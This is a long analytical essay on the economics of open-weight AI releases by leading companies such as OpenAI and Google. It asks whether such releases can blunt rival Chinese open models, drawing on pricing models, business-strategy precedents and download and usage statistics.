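Many of the signatories sell things people need to use a free model. Nvidia makes chips, Dell makes servers and Microsoft rents out computing. OpenAI had more to lose, and it was not among the 25 signatories that Constantin (2026) counted on the day of publication in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Anthropic and Google were also absent. Xinhua's list a day later had 32 signatories, including OpenAI.

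### American weights in Chinese hands

Anyone can download the weights of American open models, including Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama. In the Action Plan's chapter on international policy, the administration says it wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment", yet in the chapter on innovation it calls for leading open models, which those adversaries could download for free.

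This problem grows more serious as the American model gets better. Chinese developers gained little from the abilities of gpt-oss because they already had stronger open models, though they could still study how OpenAI had built it. An American model well ahead of Kimi would help them a lot, and the administration says it wants that kind of model. Weaker counter-releases largely avoid this problem, but they do less to make American models the standard.

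FedScoop reported that critics of the plan worry about attackers as well as China. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that users can often easily remove an open model's safeguards, but concludes that the United States should make safer open models a national priority so that it does not leave the field to China. Safer American models could help ordinary users by making their agents harder to hijack, but they would do much less to stop criminals, who can choose whichever model refuses least.

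### Encouragement or coincidence

OpenAI released gpt-oss thirteen days after the Action Plan, but the plan did not cause the release. Thirteen days is far too short a time to train and test a model, and Altman had announced in March 2025 that an open model was coming. The plan may have made the timing more attractive, or OpenAI may have known roughly what the plan would contain, but Altman pointed to Chinese models when he explained the decision to journalists.

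The evidence that the plan influenced Google is no stronger. Google had released three generations of Gemma before the plan. Gemma 4 came out a little over eight months after it with a more permissive licence, but competition from Qwen explains the licence change at least as well as anything the US government did.

Government support may have worked less directly, by making openness politically useful. Zuckerberg published his essay on American open models, which included requests to Washington, six days after officials described the testing exemption. OpenAI joined the open-weights statement within about a day of headlines about its absence. Both companies evidently cared how they looked on this issue. But Meta had said in April that it hoped to open future versions of Muse Spark, and signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than releasing a model.

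The link between government support and open models is clearest at Ai2, because the government is paying for its models, but Ai2 has no leading closed model to protect. The time since the Action Plan is a reasonable test of whether government support leads companies with such a model to release open ones. The administration supported open models for the sixteen months after gpt-oss came out, but OpenAI did not release a general-purpose successor in that time.

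## Whether a counter-release can blunt a spoiler

Government support has evidently not been enough to persuade OpenAI to publish another general-purpose model, so the next counter-release will probably need a commercial reason. A leader might hope to restore its rent, the profit it earns above what a competitive market would allow. It might also want to win users from a rival's free model, and hope that losing them will discourage the rival from publishing its next model.

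A release can achieve one of a leading company's aims and work against another. If everyone downloads the leader's free model, the leader takes the spoiler's users but also gives its own customers a reason to stop paying.

### A market with one paid model and one free one

An invented example shows how large that cost could be. One company sells a closed model of quality 1 at a price p, and running the model costs nothing. The best free model has a lower quality, s. Users differ in how much they care about quality, and a number r measures this for each of them. It runs evenly from 0 to 1 across the users, so a tenth of them are below 0.1 and half are below 0.5. A user gets a benefit of r from the closed model and r × s from the free one. They pay for the closed model if it leaves them better off after the price:

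r − p > r × s, which is the same as r > p / (1 − s)

The share of users who pay is therefore 1 − p / (1 − s), and the leader's profit is the price times that share:

profit = p × (1 − p / (1 − s))

The profit is largest when p = (1 − s) / 2. Half the users pay at that price, and the profit is (1 − s) / 4.

| Quality of the best free model | Leader's best price | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No free model | 0.50 | 0.25 |
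| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A free model of quality 0.6 reduces the leader's profit by 60%. Half the users pay the leader with or without the free model, so the whole loss comes from the price cut the leader makes to keep them.

Suppose the leader now publishes a model of quality 0.7. All the free users switch to it because it is better than the rival's. But the paying customers also have a better free alternative, so the leader has to cut its price again, and its profit falls from 0.10 to 0.075. Half of users don't pay, so the loss of 0.025 comes to 0.05 per free user. The release is worthwhile only if each free user is worth more than that to the leader in some other way, and 0.05 is a third of what a paying customer now pays.

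The leader could instead match the rival by publishing a model of quality 0.6. That costs nothing, because the best free model is no better than before. But it also gives the rival's users no reason to switch. If half of them switch anyway, the leader gets half as many free users as it would with the better model. The better model is then worth its cost only if a free user is worth more than 0.10.

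By publishing a model of quality 0.61, the leader would win every free user and lose only 0.0025, but the rival can publish one of 0.62 the next month. After ten such steps, the best free model is at 0.70, the leader has lost the same 0.025, and the users have switched ten times. Real users would not switch for such small improvements, which is another reason a leader might have to publish something clearly better.

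In this market a counter-release cannot restore the leader's rent. The leader's profit depends on the best free model available, which never gets worse because nobody can take back published weights. At best, a release leaves sales of the closed model unchanged. Users gain about 0.0375 in total from the 0.7 release, which is more than the leader loses, so a government could reasonably want a release that the company does not.

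The leader can recover some of its lost profit by improving the model it sells. If the closed model's quality rises from 1 to 1.1 and the best free model stays at 0.6, profit rises from 0.10 to 0.125. OpenAI's timing in August 2025 is consistent with this. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% and the closed o4-mini 81.4%, according to Willison in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*. That small gap would have made o4-mini hard to sell for long, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after releasing gpt-oss-120b. Similarly, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Opus 5 went to the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

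### Trust, hosting and what buyers will pay

In the example, matching a rival costs the leader nothing because everyone values the rival's model equally, which many real customers do not. If all users distrust a Chinese developer enough to treat its 0.6 model as if it were 0.4, the leader can charge more and earns 0.15. If the leader then publishes its own trusted model of quality 0.6, its profit drops to 0.10. A counter-release by a trusted company therefore reduces profit most among the customers whom the spoiler could not win over.

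OpenAI took that risk with gpt-oss, but the risk is smaller now. A bank that wants an American open model can already download Amazon's Ergo or Meta's Muse Spark Open, so another one from OpenAI would change the bank's choices less.

Some customers would not accept model weights alone from anyone. Taboga argues that people buy a service of which the weights are only one part. The service also includes the software that directs the model and calls its tools, access to current information, the servers, and a contract that makes someone liable if things go wrong. Banks, hospitals and public bodies often require the contract. For them, even a very good free model is a poor substitute until another company builds a service around it, so a spoiler takes less of the leader's rent than its benchmark scores would suggest.

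Hosting also costs money, and its quality varies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 and found that speed, maximum text length and error behaviour differed considerably between hosts, while listed prices differed less. A customer who picks the cheapest host may get worse service from the same weights.

Adding a running cost of 0.06 per user to both models in the example doesn't change the leader's profit, because the price of using each one rises by the same amount. But the users who care least about quality now use nothing. With fewer free users, each would have to be worth about 0.06 instead of 0.05 to justify a release of quality 0.7. A small model like gpt-oss-20b is an exception, since many people can run it on a computer they already own.

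The assumption about how buyers respond to prices is harder to defend. At the leader's best price in the example, a 10% price cut brings in 10% more customers. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, and concluded that closed models keep the high-value tasks while open ones take high volumes of cheaper work. If buyers care that little about price, a free rival takes less from the leader than the example implies, and a counter-release costs the leader less too.

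But that figure comes from comparing different models, and better models usually cost more. People may use an expensive model heavily because it is good, which would hide the effect of its price. If customers really were so indifferent to price, a company could raise its prices a great deal and lose almost nobody, so it would be odd if no company had tried. Taboga also cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

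The example also assumes a fixed number of users, but the real market has grown. Taboga estimates that weekly use of the four leading American companies' closed models on OpenRouter grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, while their share of traffic fell from 64% to 23%. Token counts don't measure profit, and prices fell over that period. But a leader's total earnings can rise even as free models reduce what it earns from each customer, so rising revenue is not evidence that a counter-release restored anything.

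### Selling against oneself

Cannibalization is the loss of a company's own sales to its cheaper product. Companies accept some of it when the cheap version brings in enough new customers. In 1990 IBM introduced a laser printer that was half as fast as its existing one and much less expensive. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), PC Magazine found the two machines identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down. In *Damaged Goods* (1996), Deneckere and McAfee gave such products their name and showed that they can leave the seller and all the buyers better off.

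Whether it is profitable to offer a weaker version of a product depends on how much customers value it relative to the full one. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) considers a seller with no competitors whose two versions cost the same to make. If the weaker version is worth the same fraction of the full one to every customer, the seller always does better without it. In the invented market, a model of quality 0.7 gives everyone 70% of the benefit, so a leader with no rivals would publish nothing.

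Releasing a weaker version can be profitable if it is worth relatively little to the customers who would pay the most. McAfee describes the ideal version as offering "basic functionality with no high value services". In the example, suppose the leader's free model has quality 0.7 for ordinary work but is no use beyond that, so no user gets a benefit above 0.35, the level reached at r = 0.5. The most demanding users get more from the rival's model, so their best free alternative is the same as before. The leader does best by raising its price slightly, to 0.233, and selling to 42% of users. Its profit is 0.097, compared with 0.10 before the release. All the other users take its free model, and for the release to break even, each has to be worth only about 0.005 to the leader, a tenth of the earlier figure.

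Gemma poses fairly little threat to Google's sales of Gemini, because it is too small for much of the work that companies pay to use Gemini for. OpenAI's gpt-oss models had weaknesses that would put off a large business, but they were very good at programming, which is one of the things developers pay for. OpenAI could have protected its sales better by releasing a model that was pleasant to chat with but bad at code, though developers would have had little use for it.

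Open weights limit how a company can weaken a product. McAfee describes a Sharp DVD player that could play European discs, but the plastic cover on its remote control hid the necessary button. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover. Anyone who downloads a strong model can similarly use fine-tuning to restore abilities that were switched off, so the company cannot expect them to stay off. It has to leave those abilities out, most reliably by making the model small.

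IBM's slow printer was also a response to Hewlett-Packard, which had entered the cheap end of the market with its LaserJet IIP. IBM's printer was slightly faster. Johnson and Myatt (2002), in *Multiproduct Quality Competition*, call such a product a "fighting brand" and ask when one makes sense. When customers can already buy a cheap substitute from a rival, a company does less harm to sales of its expensive product by adding a cheap one of its own. But the rival has also made the cheap end less profitable, so the company has less to gain there.

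Whether a company adds a cheap version in response to a rival depends on marginal revenue, the extra income from selling one more unit. If marginal revenue falls steadily as sales rise, as it does when users are spread evenly, the company never adds a cheap version and may drop one it already has. It may add one if customers form separate groups, such as homes and businesses. The AI market looks more like the second case, with many developers who want a free model to run themselves and fewer companies with big budgets. However, OpenAI earns nothing from downloads of its open-weight models, unlike IBM, which charged for its cheap printers.

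Johnson and Myatt also find that, where marginal revenue falls steadily, a company is more likely to abandon the cheap end of the market as its rival's products improve. As competition increased, the computer maker DEC stopped selling home PCs in 1996 and concentrated on expensive desktops and servers. OpenAI did not follow up gpt-oss while Chinese open models kept improving, which fits this pattern, though OpenAI may have had other priorities.

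The leader's existing profits give it less reason to publish than a newcomer has. This is a version of what economists call the replacement effect. *Product Innovation Incentives* summarises Kenneth Arrow's 1962 result that a secure monopolist has less incentive than a competitive firm to invest in a better production process, because part of what it would earn from the invention only replaces profit it already has. For new products the monopolist can have the stronger incentive, but only if the new product is better than the old one, and a counter-release is deliberately worse than the leader's existing product.

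Data on past releases are consistent with this. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) compared major models on a widely used benchmark and found that a model scoring 10 points above the best open one was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open, though this is only a correlation. Large technology companies were 20% more likely than other for-profit developers to publish a model of the same quality, which would make sense if they had more to gain from other products.

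### What a free user is worth

Other products matter because some are complements, or products people use together, such as cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, wrote in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." He argued that IBM spent millions on free software because it was becoming a consulting company, and clients who save money on software have more to spend on consultants. In *Laws of Tech*, Gwern says the idea probably came from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by Carl Shapiro and the Google economist Hal Varian.

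Google sells several complements to Gemma, including phones that can run it and rented servers. OpenAI mostly sells access to better models, for which gpt-oss is a substitute. A leading company in that position risks repeating what Spolsky saw as a mistake by Sun Microsystems, which made its money from computers. Giving away office software was a sensible way for Sun to sell more of them. But Sun also promoted Java, which lets the same program run on any manufacturer's machine, and so made its own computers easier to replace.

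If OpenAI sells few complements, the value of its free users has to come mainly from those who later pay for a closed model. OpenAI simplified upgrading by making gpt-oss compatible with its Responses API, through which it sells its closed models. In the example, an upgraded user pays 0.15 and a free user has to be worth 0.05, so the release would need to produce one paying customer for every three free users, not counting customers who would have upgraded from Qwen to GPT anyway. That is a high rate, although a free model that demanding customers don't want would need far fewer upgrades.

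People who run the weights themselves also give the company no data. Taboga counts customers' conversations and corrections among the leading companies' most valuable assets, because a company collects them as it serves its users and nobody else can easily buy them. OpenAI gets some of this data from people who use the free version of ChatGPT but none from people who run gpt-oss on their laptops.

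For many users, a leader can therefore answer a spoiler better with a cheap closed model than with an open one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna costs about as much per token as gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI gets the money and the data from Luna and can later raise its price or withdraw it. A cheap closed model doesn't meet the needs of hospitals and others that need the weights themselves, but an open release loses the leader few sales among them.

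A free user might also become attached to the leader's models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using a mathematical model in which a company builds an application on a developer's AI. The company learns the AI's strengths and failings as it works, which makes the same family of models cheaper to adapt in future. The developer chooses its fee and how much information and tooling to share, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. Sharing more helps the company now, but it also makes the competitor's AI easier to adopt.

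If the customer learns little that is specific to one developer's models, the developer shares everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave when the competitor arrives. If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the fee high but shares less, to make leaving harder. This learning must be strong before the developer gains by charging a low fee, sharing more and earning the money back later. Xu and colleagues also find that customers are harder to keep when their experience carries over to another developer's models.

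That last finding is bad news for a leader that hopes to win loyalty with free weights. Developers have already moved from Llama to Qwen and Kimi, and a company that attracts them with a better free model can lose them the same way. Regular releases such as Gemma's should keep them longer, because developers can apply what they learned from one version to the next.

### Whether the rival would stop

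Stopping a rival's next release could be worth more to the leader than taking users from the rival's last one. In the example, suppose the best free model has quality 0.6 and the rival plans to publish one of 0.8 in six months. The leader publishes its own model of 0.7 now, which reduces its profit by 0.025 a year for half a year, or 0.0125 in total. If the rival goes ahead, the leader loses nothing further, because the rival's better model would have forced the same price cut anyway. If the rival gives up, the leader keeps earning 0.075 a year instead of 0.05. The release pays for itself if the chance that the rival gives up is more than 50% when that advantage lasts one year, or more than 25% when it lasts two.

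How likely the rival is to give up depends on what it wants. A small company may publish weights to attract developers, sell them hosting and impress investors. If a leader's free model draws those developers away, the small company will have less money for its next training run and might stop publishing weights, or stop training large models.

However, a counter-release helps a spoiler, a company that publishes weights only to reduce the leader's profits. In the example, releasing the 0.7 model costs the leader 0.025 and the spoiler nothing. The spoiler may even decide it can skip its next release. From outside this would look like successful deterrence, but the leader would have caused part of the loss the spoiler intended.

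Share prices give some idea of which companies are vulnerable. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, fell 35.1% in two days, and those of another Chinese developer, MiniMax, fell 17.1%, according to Taboga. Alibaba fell only 0.7% and Tencent 1.3%, although both publish strong open models. Company earnings and the conflict between the United States and Iran may also have moved prices, so this is rough evidence. Still, investors apparently saw a strong new open model as a serious threat to companies that depend on selling AI models and a minor one to conglomerates. An excellent open model from OpenAI would presumably have a similar effect. It might discourage Zhipu or MiniMax, but Alibaba can lose most of Qwen's users and still afford to train the next version.

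Public money makes deterrence even harder, because a company with a patient backer can keep releasing models after an ordinary one would have run out of money. Taboga mentions state-backed investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers that reduce Chinese companies' computing bills, but warns that nobody can tell how much of any one model's low price comes from such support.

Limit pricing is the practice of cutting prices to keep a competitor out of a market. It may not work, because a competitor cares about the prices it will face after it enters, and the established company can change its prices by then. *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) concluded that a rational competitor who knows everything relevant would ignore the low price. If the established company has private information, for example about its costs, a low price can signal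 that its costs are low. But competitors understand why the company might want to send that signal, and entry can be less likely, equally likely or more likely than if they had known the costs from the start.

A free model could also be a limited signal. Rivals can download it and measure how good it is, so the only new information it could signal is what the leader has not published, such as how cheaply it trains models or how strong its next one is. A company that gives away a good model two days before launching a much better one looks as if it has plenty in reserve. Taboga reports speculation that American companies hold back finished models to release when a competitor catches up, but says no public evidence confirms it.

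One advantage of published weights over a low price is that the leader cannot withdraw them. Judd (1985), in *Credible Spatial Preemption*, studied companies that fill a market with their own products to keep competitors out. If a competitor enters anyway, the established company often prefers to withdraw the product that competes with it, so that a price war over that product does not hurt sales of the others. Competitors can foresee this, so they are less afraid to enter, especially when withdrawing a product is cheap. A leader that has published its weights does not have the option to withdraw.

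The commitment weakens, however, because models become outdated, as gpt-oss-120b did in little more than a year. Weights the leader has already published pose little threat to a competitor planning a release for next year. That competitor has to worry about the leader's next open model, which the leader is free not to publish.

A leader could deal with this by building a reputation for answering every release. In a paper on predatory pricing, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) cite evidence that IBM fought the makers of compatible add-on equipment partly because it feared that a weak response would encourage more of them. They also suggest that fierce coffee price wars in some eastern American cities helped persuade Procter & Gamble not to bring its Folger's brand to New York. Such a reputation requires a response to nearly every release. OpenAI has released the weights of one pair of general-purpose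 models since 2019. Google has released models more often, but they have been too small to deter anyone from training a model like Kimi.

The Chinese government may be more likely than any American company to stop the releases. According to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026), Chinese authorities had met large technology companies by early July 2026 to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Moonshot has published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro since then, so any restrictions have not stopped the strongest series. If restrictions did stop it, the existing weights would stay in circulation, but the gap between them and the leaders' closed models would gradually widen, and the leaders' rent would recover, though not because of an American counter-release.

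### Microsoft's free browser and other comparisons

Technology companies have given away software before to protect their other businesses. Taboga compares American AI companies' open-weight releases to Microsoft's decision to support Linux, the free operating system, on its cloud service, and to Oracle's purchase of the developer of MySQL, a free database. The comparison fits Google reasonably well but OpenAI less well, because Microsoft rented out the servers on which people ran Linux, and OpenAI has no comparable business hosting gpt-oss. Taboga also warns that a company dependent on income from models could see its margins shrink before it has built other sources of profit.

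Internet Explorer is the best-known case of a rich company answering a rival with a free product. Netscape had called its browser "freeware" from the start and planned to make money from server software, though it found that customers would pay for the browser as well. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away because browsers are a complement to Windows. Netscape later published its browser's source code. Spolsky interprets this as an attempt to stop Microsoft from controlling every browser, since that control might have let Microsoft charge more for Windows. He admits that Netscape's managers may not have had a strategy. The server software did badly, and AOL dropped it after buying Netscape.

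OpenAI and Google were earning their money from other products when they published their free models, as Microsoft was when it made Internet Explorer free. Microsoft gave up little by doing so, because people who downloaded the browser still needed Windows. A company that downloads gpt-oss, however, may need less of what OpenAI sells. Microsoft also shipped its browser with Windows, and most people used it without having to choose it, whereas developers pick gpt-oss from a long list of free models on Hugging Face. Google can come closer to Microsoft's position by building small models into Android.

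Microsoft could also profit from beating Netscape because it controlled future versions of its browser, which people could not copy and develop for themselves. A company that drives out its competitors with open weights has no such control. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing, OpenAI's closed models would still have to compete with free copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro and of any open model OpenAI had published to make them stop.

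## Whether the releases won users back

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the two gpt-oss models had 106 million downloads on Hugging Face by May 23, 2026, and that each was the most downloaded open model in its size class. Chinese models also gained users quickly over the same period, and by most measures they gained more than gpt-oss did. It is harder to tell whether gpt-oss took users from them, because every way of counting users misses something important.

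### Four ways of counting users

The most common measure of a model's use is downloads from Hugging Face, which counts each request for the model's files, whether from a person or a program. Many software companies run automated tests that may download the same small model each time, while a bank may download a large model once and run it on its own servers for years.

Derivatives are versions of a model that other people have altered and published. They show which models developers build on, since fine-tuning a model takes more effort than downloading it. But a company can keep its altered version private, and some published derivatives only convert the files to another format.

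Routing services such as OpenRouter count the tokens each model processes. These counts come closest to measuring actual use, but the services' users are not typical customers, because they usually want to compare models or switch between them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) did not rely on OpenRouter in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, partly because its figures favour models that have no paid interface elsewhere.

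Surveys can detect use that leaves no public trace, but a company that tries a model once a month may give the same answer as one that runs its whole business on it.

Suppose model A is tiny and model B is huge. One company's automatic tests fetch A 200 times a day, although nobody reads what it writes, and ten people download A to fine-tune it and publish the results. Five hosting companies and a bank download B once each. The hosts serve B to thousands of people through a routing service, and the bank uses it privately. After 30 days the figures are:

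| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 6,010 | 6 |
| Published derivatives | 10 | 0 |
| Tokens through the routing service | 0 | 10 billion |

A leads on two measures, but B is used for nearly all the work. Longpre and colleagues count only one download per user per day, which would reduce A's total to 40. That is a big improvement, though A would still be ahead.

Downloads and usage can also differ for real models. Meta's Llama models gained about 152 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, though none was among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter during that period. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, accounted for 27.2% of the top ten's tokens by January, with no comparable rise in downloads.

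Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date among models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer 2026 report. Even the smaller gpt-oss model has far more than a billion parameters, so OpenAI doesn't compete for most of these downloads. A good part of Alibaba's lead comes from models too small to replace a ChatGPT subscription.

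Totals for the same measure can differ widely between sources. Alibaba said its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and had more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives at about the same time, according to Constellation Research. Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million Qwen downloads in total by March 2026. Alibaba may have included more models and other download sites, but its figures are not comparable with anyone else's.

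### Before and after August 2025

Longpre and colleagues provide a baseline, because their data end in August 2025, the month OpenAI released gpt-oss. They studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators. They counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, to exclude old models that software keeps downloading automatically. In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese developers received 17.1% of these downloads and those from American developers 15.8%. More than half went to models from individuals and international online groups, many of whom repackage other developers' work.

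Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026. Lambert campaigns for American open models, so he has a reason to stress China's lead, but the underlying counts come from Hugging Face and OpenRouter. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The following shares come from their figures:

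| Share | Before gpt-oss | After gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, total downloads to date | 29% (March 2025) | 56% (March 2026) |
| American models, total downloads to date | 52% (March 2025) | 35% (March 2026) |
| Llama, new derivatives | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
| Qwen, new derivatives | 1% (January 2024) | 69% (February 2026) |
| Llama, OpenRouter tokens | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (January 2026) |
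| DeepSeek, OpenRouter tokens | 75.6% (June 2025) | 31.1% (January 2026) |
| All Chinese models, OpenRouter tokens | at least 75.6% (June 2025) | 72.7% (January 2026) |

The OpenRouter shares cover only the ten most used open models each month, and closed models are not part of the total.

Most rows show Chinese models taking share from American ones, but much of that shift came before August 2025. Qwen had become developers' first choice for fine-tuning by mid-2024. From May 2025 it had at least 40% of new derivatives, while Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about 10%.

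The last row is the exception. DeepSeek alone had 75.6% of the tokens in June 2025, so all Chinese models together had at least that much. Seven months later they had 72.7%. Models from other countries had therefore gained at least 2.9 percentage points, even though Llama had dropped out of the top ten. The release of gpt-oss is a likely reason for the gain. However, two months of data are too few to show a trend, and the total leaves out every model below tenth place.

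Hugging Face (2026) reported in spring that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads, ahead of US models. Longpre and colleagues had found a Chinese share of 17.1% for the year to August 2025, but the two analyses may count repackaged models differently, so the difference may exaggerate the growth or not reflect growth at all.

Later figures are mostly consistent with this. Developers published 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Constellation Research. At that pace, the total of 151,448 would have reached roughly 173,000 to 177,000 by the end of November. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, gives a total of more than 170,000. The pace apparently slowed little, if at all, in the months when Meta and Nvidia released new open models.

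Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of August 3–9, 2026, and American models handled 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper, but Mozilla also found Chinese models well ahead on OpenRouter that month. Eight of the ten most used models had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese.

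### Where gpt-oss was strongest

OpenAI did best with models between 100 and 250 billion parameters. By May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as the next model in that class, an older one from the French company Mistral. The most downloaded Chinese model of that size, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, had 4.4 million. gpt-oss-120b had almost twice as many downloads as the five Chinese models in the top ten combined.

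Lambert and Brand developed a measure to compare a new model with others of its size at the same age:

relative adoption = downloads of the model after t days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after t days

A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the tenth-ranked one. gpt-oss-120b scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days, so interest in it did not fade after the launch. DeepSeek's V3.2, in the class above 250 billion parameters, stayed below 1 throughout.

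The high score partly reflects weak competition, because few developers had published strong models that could run on one data-centre chip. Automatic tests may also have inflated it. Lambert and Brand warn that developers often use models with unusual designs in tests, and OpenAI had stored most of gpt-oss in an uncommon format. But a programmer testing only that format would probably choose the smaller gpt-oss model.

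Use on OpenRouter suggests that much of the interest was real. *State of AI* covers requests from early November 2024 to the end of November 2025, when OpenAI's gpt-oss models handled 1.65 trillion tokens, compared with 14.37 trillion for DeepSeek, 5.59 trillion for Qwen, 3.96 trillion for Llama and 0.82 trillion for Google's open models. gpt-oss was available for only the last 17 of the 56 weeks, and in those weeks it averaged almost 100 billion tokens a week. That is a little under two-fifths of DeepSeek's weekly average for the whole period and nearly seven times Google's.

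Google is stronger in derivatives. Hugging Face counted 82,506 models built on Google's by the summer of 2026, more than for any other developer except Alibaba. Rai reports 418 million Hugging Face downloads for Google in 2026 through mid-August, compared with 227 million for Meta, though Google also publishes models other than Gemma. In May, the 1B version of Gemma 3 was the third most downloaded language model with less than about a billion parameters. But Lambert and Brand found that Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 had done little to change Google's position relative to Qwen.

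Counts of Hugging Face downloads and OpenRouter requests may miss some of Gemma's most important users. If an Android phone comes with a Gemma model, its owner can use the model every day without appearing in either count. A count of phones with Gemma would be more relevant to Google's business than a count of repositories, but it would include people who never use the model.

The newer American releases have had a slower start than gpt-oss. By Hugging Face's autumn report, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads. Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million after more than three months, while Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5-35B had reached 2.1 million in two weeks that spring. Lambert and Brand combine downloads for several versions of each model's files, which may make Alibaba's start look somewhat better than Meta's.

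### Whose users they were

A developer who adopted gpt-oss might otherwise have used a Chinese model, Llama, a closed model or no model at all, and the effect on OpenAI depends on which. OpenAI weakens a rival if the developer would have used DeepSeek, but mostly loses revenue if the developer would have paid for o4-mini, one of its own closed models.

China's lead in downloads grew by 405 million, from 23 million at the end of July 2025 to 428 million by March 2026. gpt-oss may have slowed that growth, but by a rough calculation it reduced the lead by at most about 158 million. OpenAI had about 79 million downloads by March 2026. If nobody had downloaded gpt-oss and everything else had stayed the same, China's lead would have been 507 million. If all those downloads had gone to Chinese models instead, it would have been 586 million.

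Few of gpt-oss's users on OpenRouter probably came from Llama, because Llama had fallen out of the top ten by August 2025. Chinese models had taken its place months earlier. Some companies that ran Llama on their own servers may have moved to gpt-oss later, perhaps because they wanted another American model, but OpenRouter would not have recorded that.

DeepSeek's sharp loss of share after gpt-oss came out is weak evidence that OpenAI took its users. Between June 2025 and January 2026, DeepSeek lost 44.5 percentage points, while Xiaomi gained 27.2 and other Chinese developers gained most of the rest. Users who had chosen DeepSeek because it was cheap and good seem to have moved to another cheap and good model, usually a Chinese one.

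Closed models clearly lost share to open ones on OpenRouter. *State of AI* found that open models had reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025, and that use stayed high after the launch weeks of major releases. The investor Tunguz put the open share at 69.1% in a 2026 snapshot that counted only models known to be open or closed. Much of this growth came from Chinese models, so a closed-model customer who switched was more likely to choose one of them than gpt-oss.

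But a falling share doesn't prove that customers left. Total token use grew enormously over this period, and many of the new tokens may have come from new users or from AI agents, which use far more tokens than a person chatting. If a company kept all its work on GPT-5 and started a new, larger project on Qwen, OpenAI's share would fall even though it had lost no business.

The timing also makes the effect of gpt-oss hard to isolate. Chinese developers released many strong open models in the summer of 2025, including Kimi K2 in July, so a comparison of June with January measures the combined effect of gpt-oss and those models. None of these studies shows how many gpt-oss users switched from Chinese models and how many switched from Llama or a closed model, or had not used a model before.

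Following the same accounts through August 2025 would be a much better test. OpenRouter could compare accounts that adopted gpt-oss with similar ones that didn't, and see which models each group stopped using. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) comes closer to this than the download counts do, because it uses OpenRouter data on individual applications. Only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month. For most applications, adopting gpt-oss would thus have meant replacing the existing model or building a new application.

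### What rivals did next

gpt-oss did not lead Chinese developers to publish less. Moonshot released five more open models in the fifteen months after it, about one every three months. Xiaomi became a major competitor in December 2025, and by August 2026 Tencent's Hy3 was the second most used model on OpenRouter. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* pointed out at the start of 2026 that adoption of Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot was still quite limited. They kept publishing anyway.

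Chinese developers also moved to larger models. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. The largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months. The simpler explanation is that developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai built big models to catch up with the best closed ones, though they may also have preferred sizes at which OpenAI offered no open model. Alibaba kept publishing models of many sizes, including some close to gpt-oss. Its Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, collected more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in a month, a record for the site.

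DeepSeek's pricing is another sign that it was under little pressure. Mozilla reports that on August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its list price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old price, the first such increase by an open-model developer. Two weeks earlier, it had overtaken Google as the developer with the most requests on OpenRouter, a position Google had held for 51 weeks. A company losing users to a rival's free model would more likely have cut its prices.

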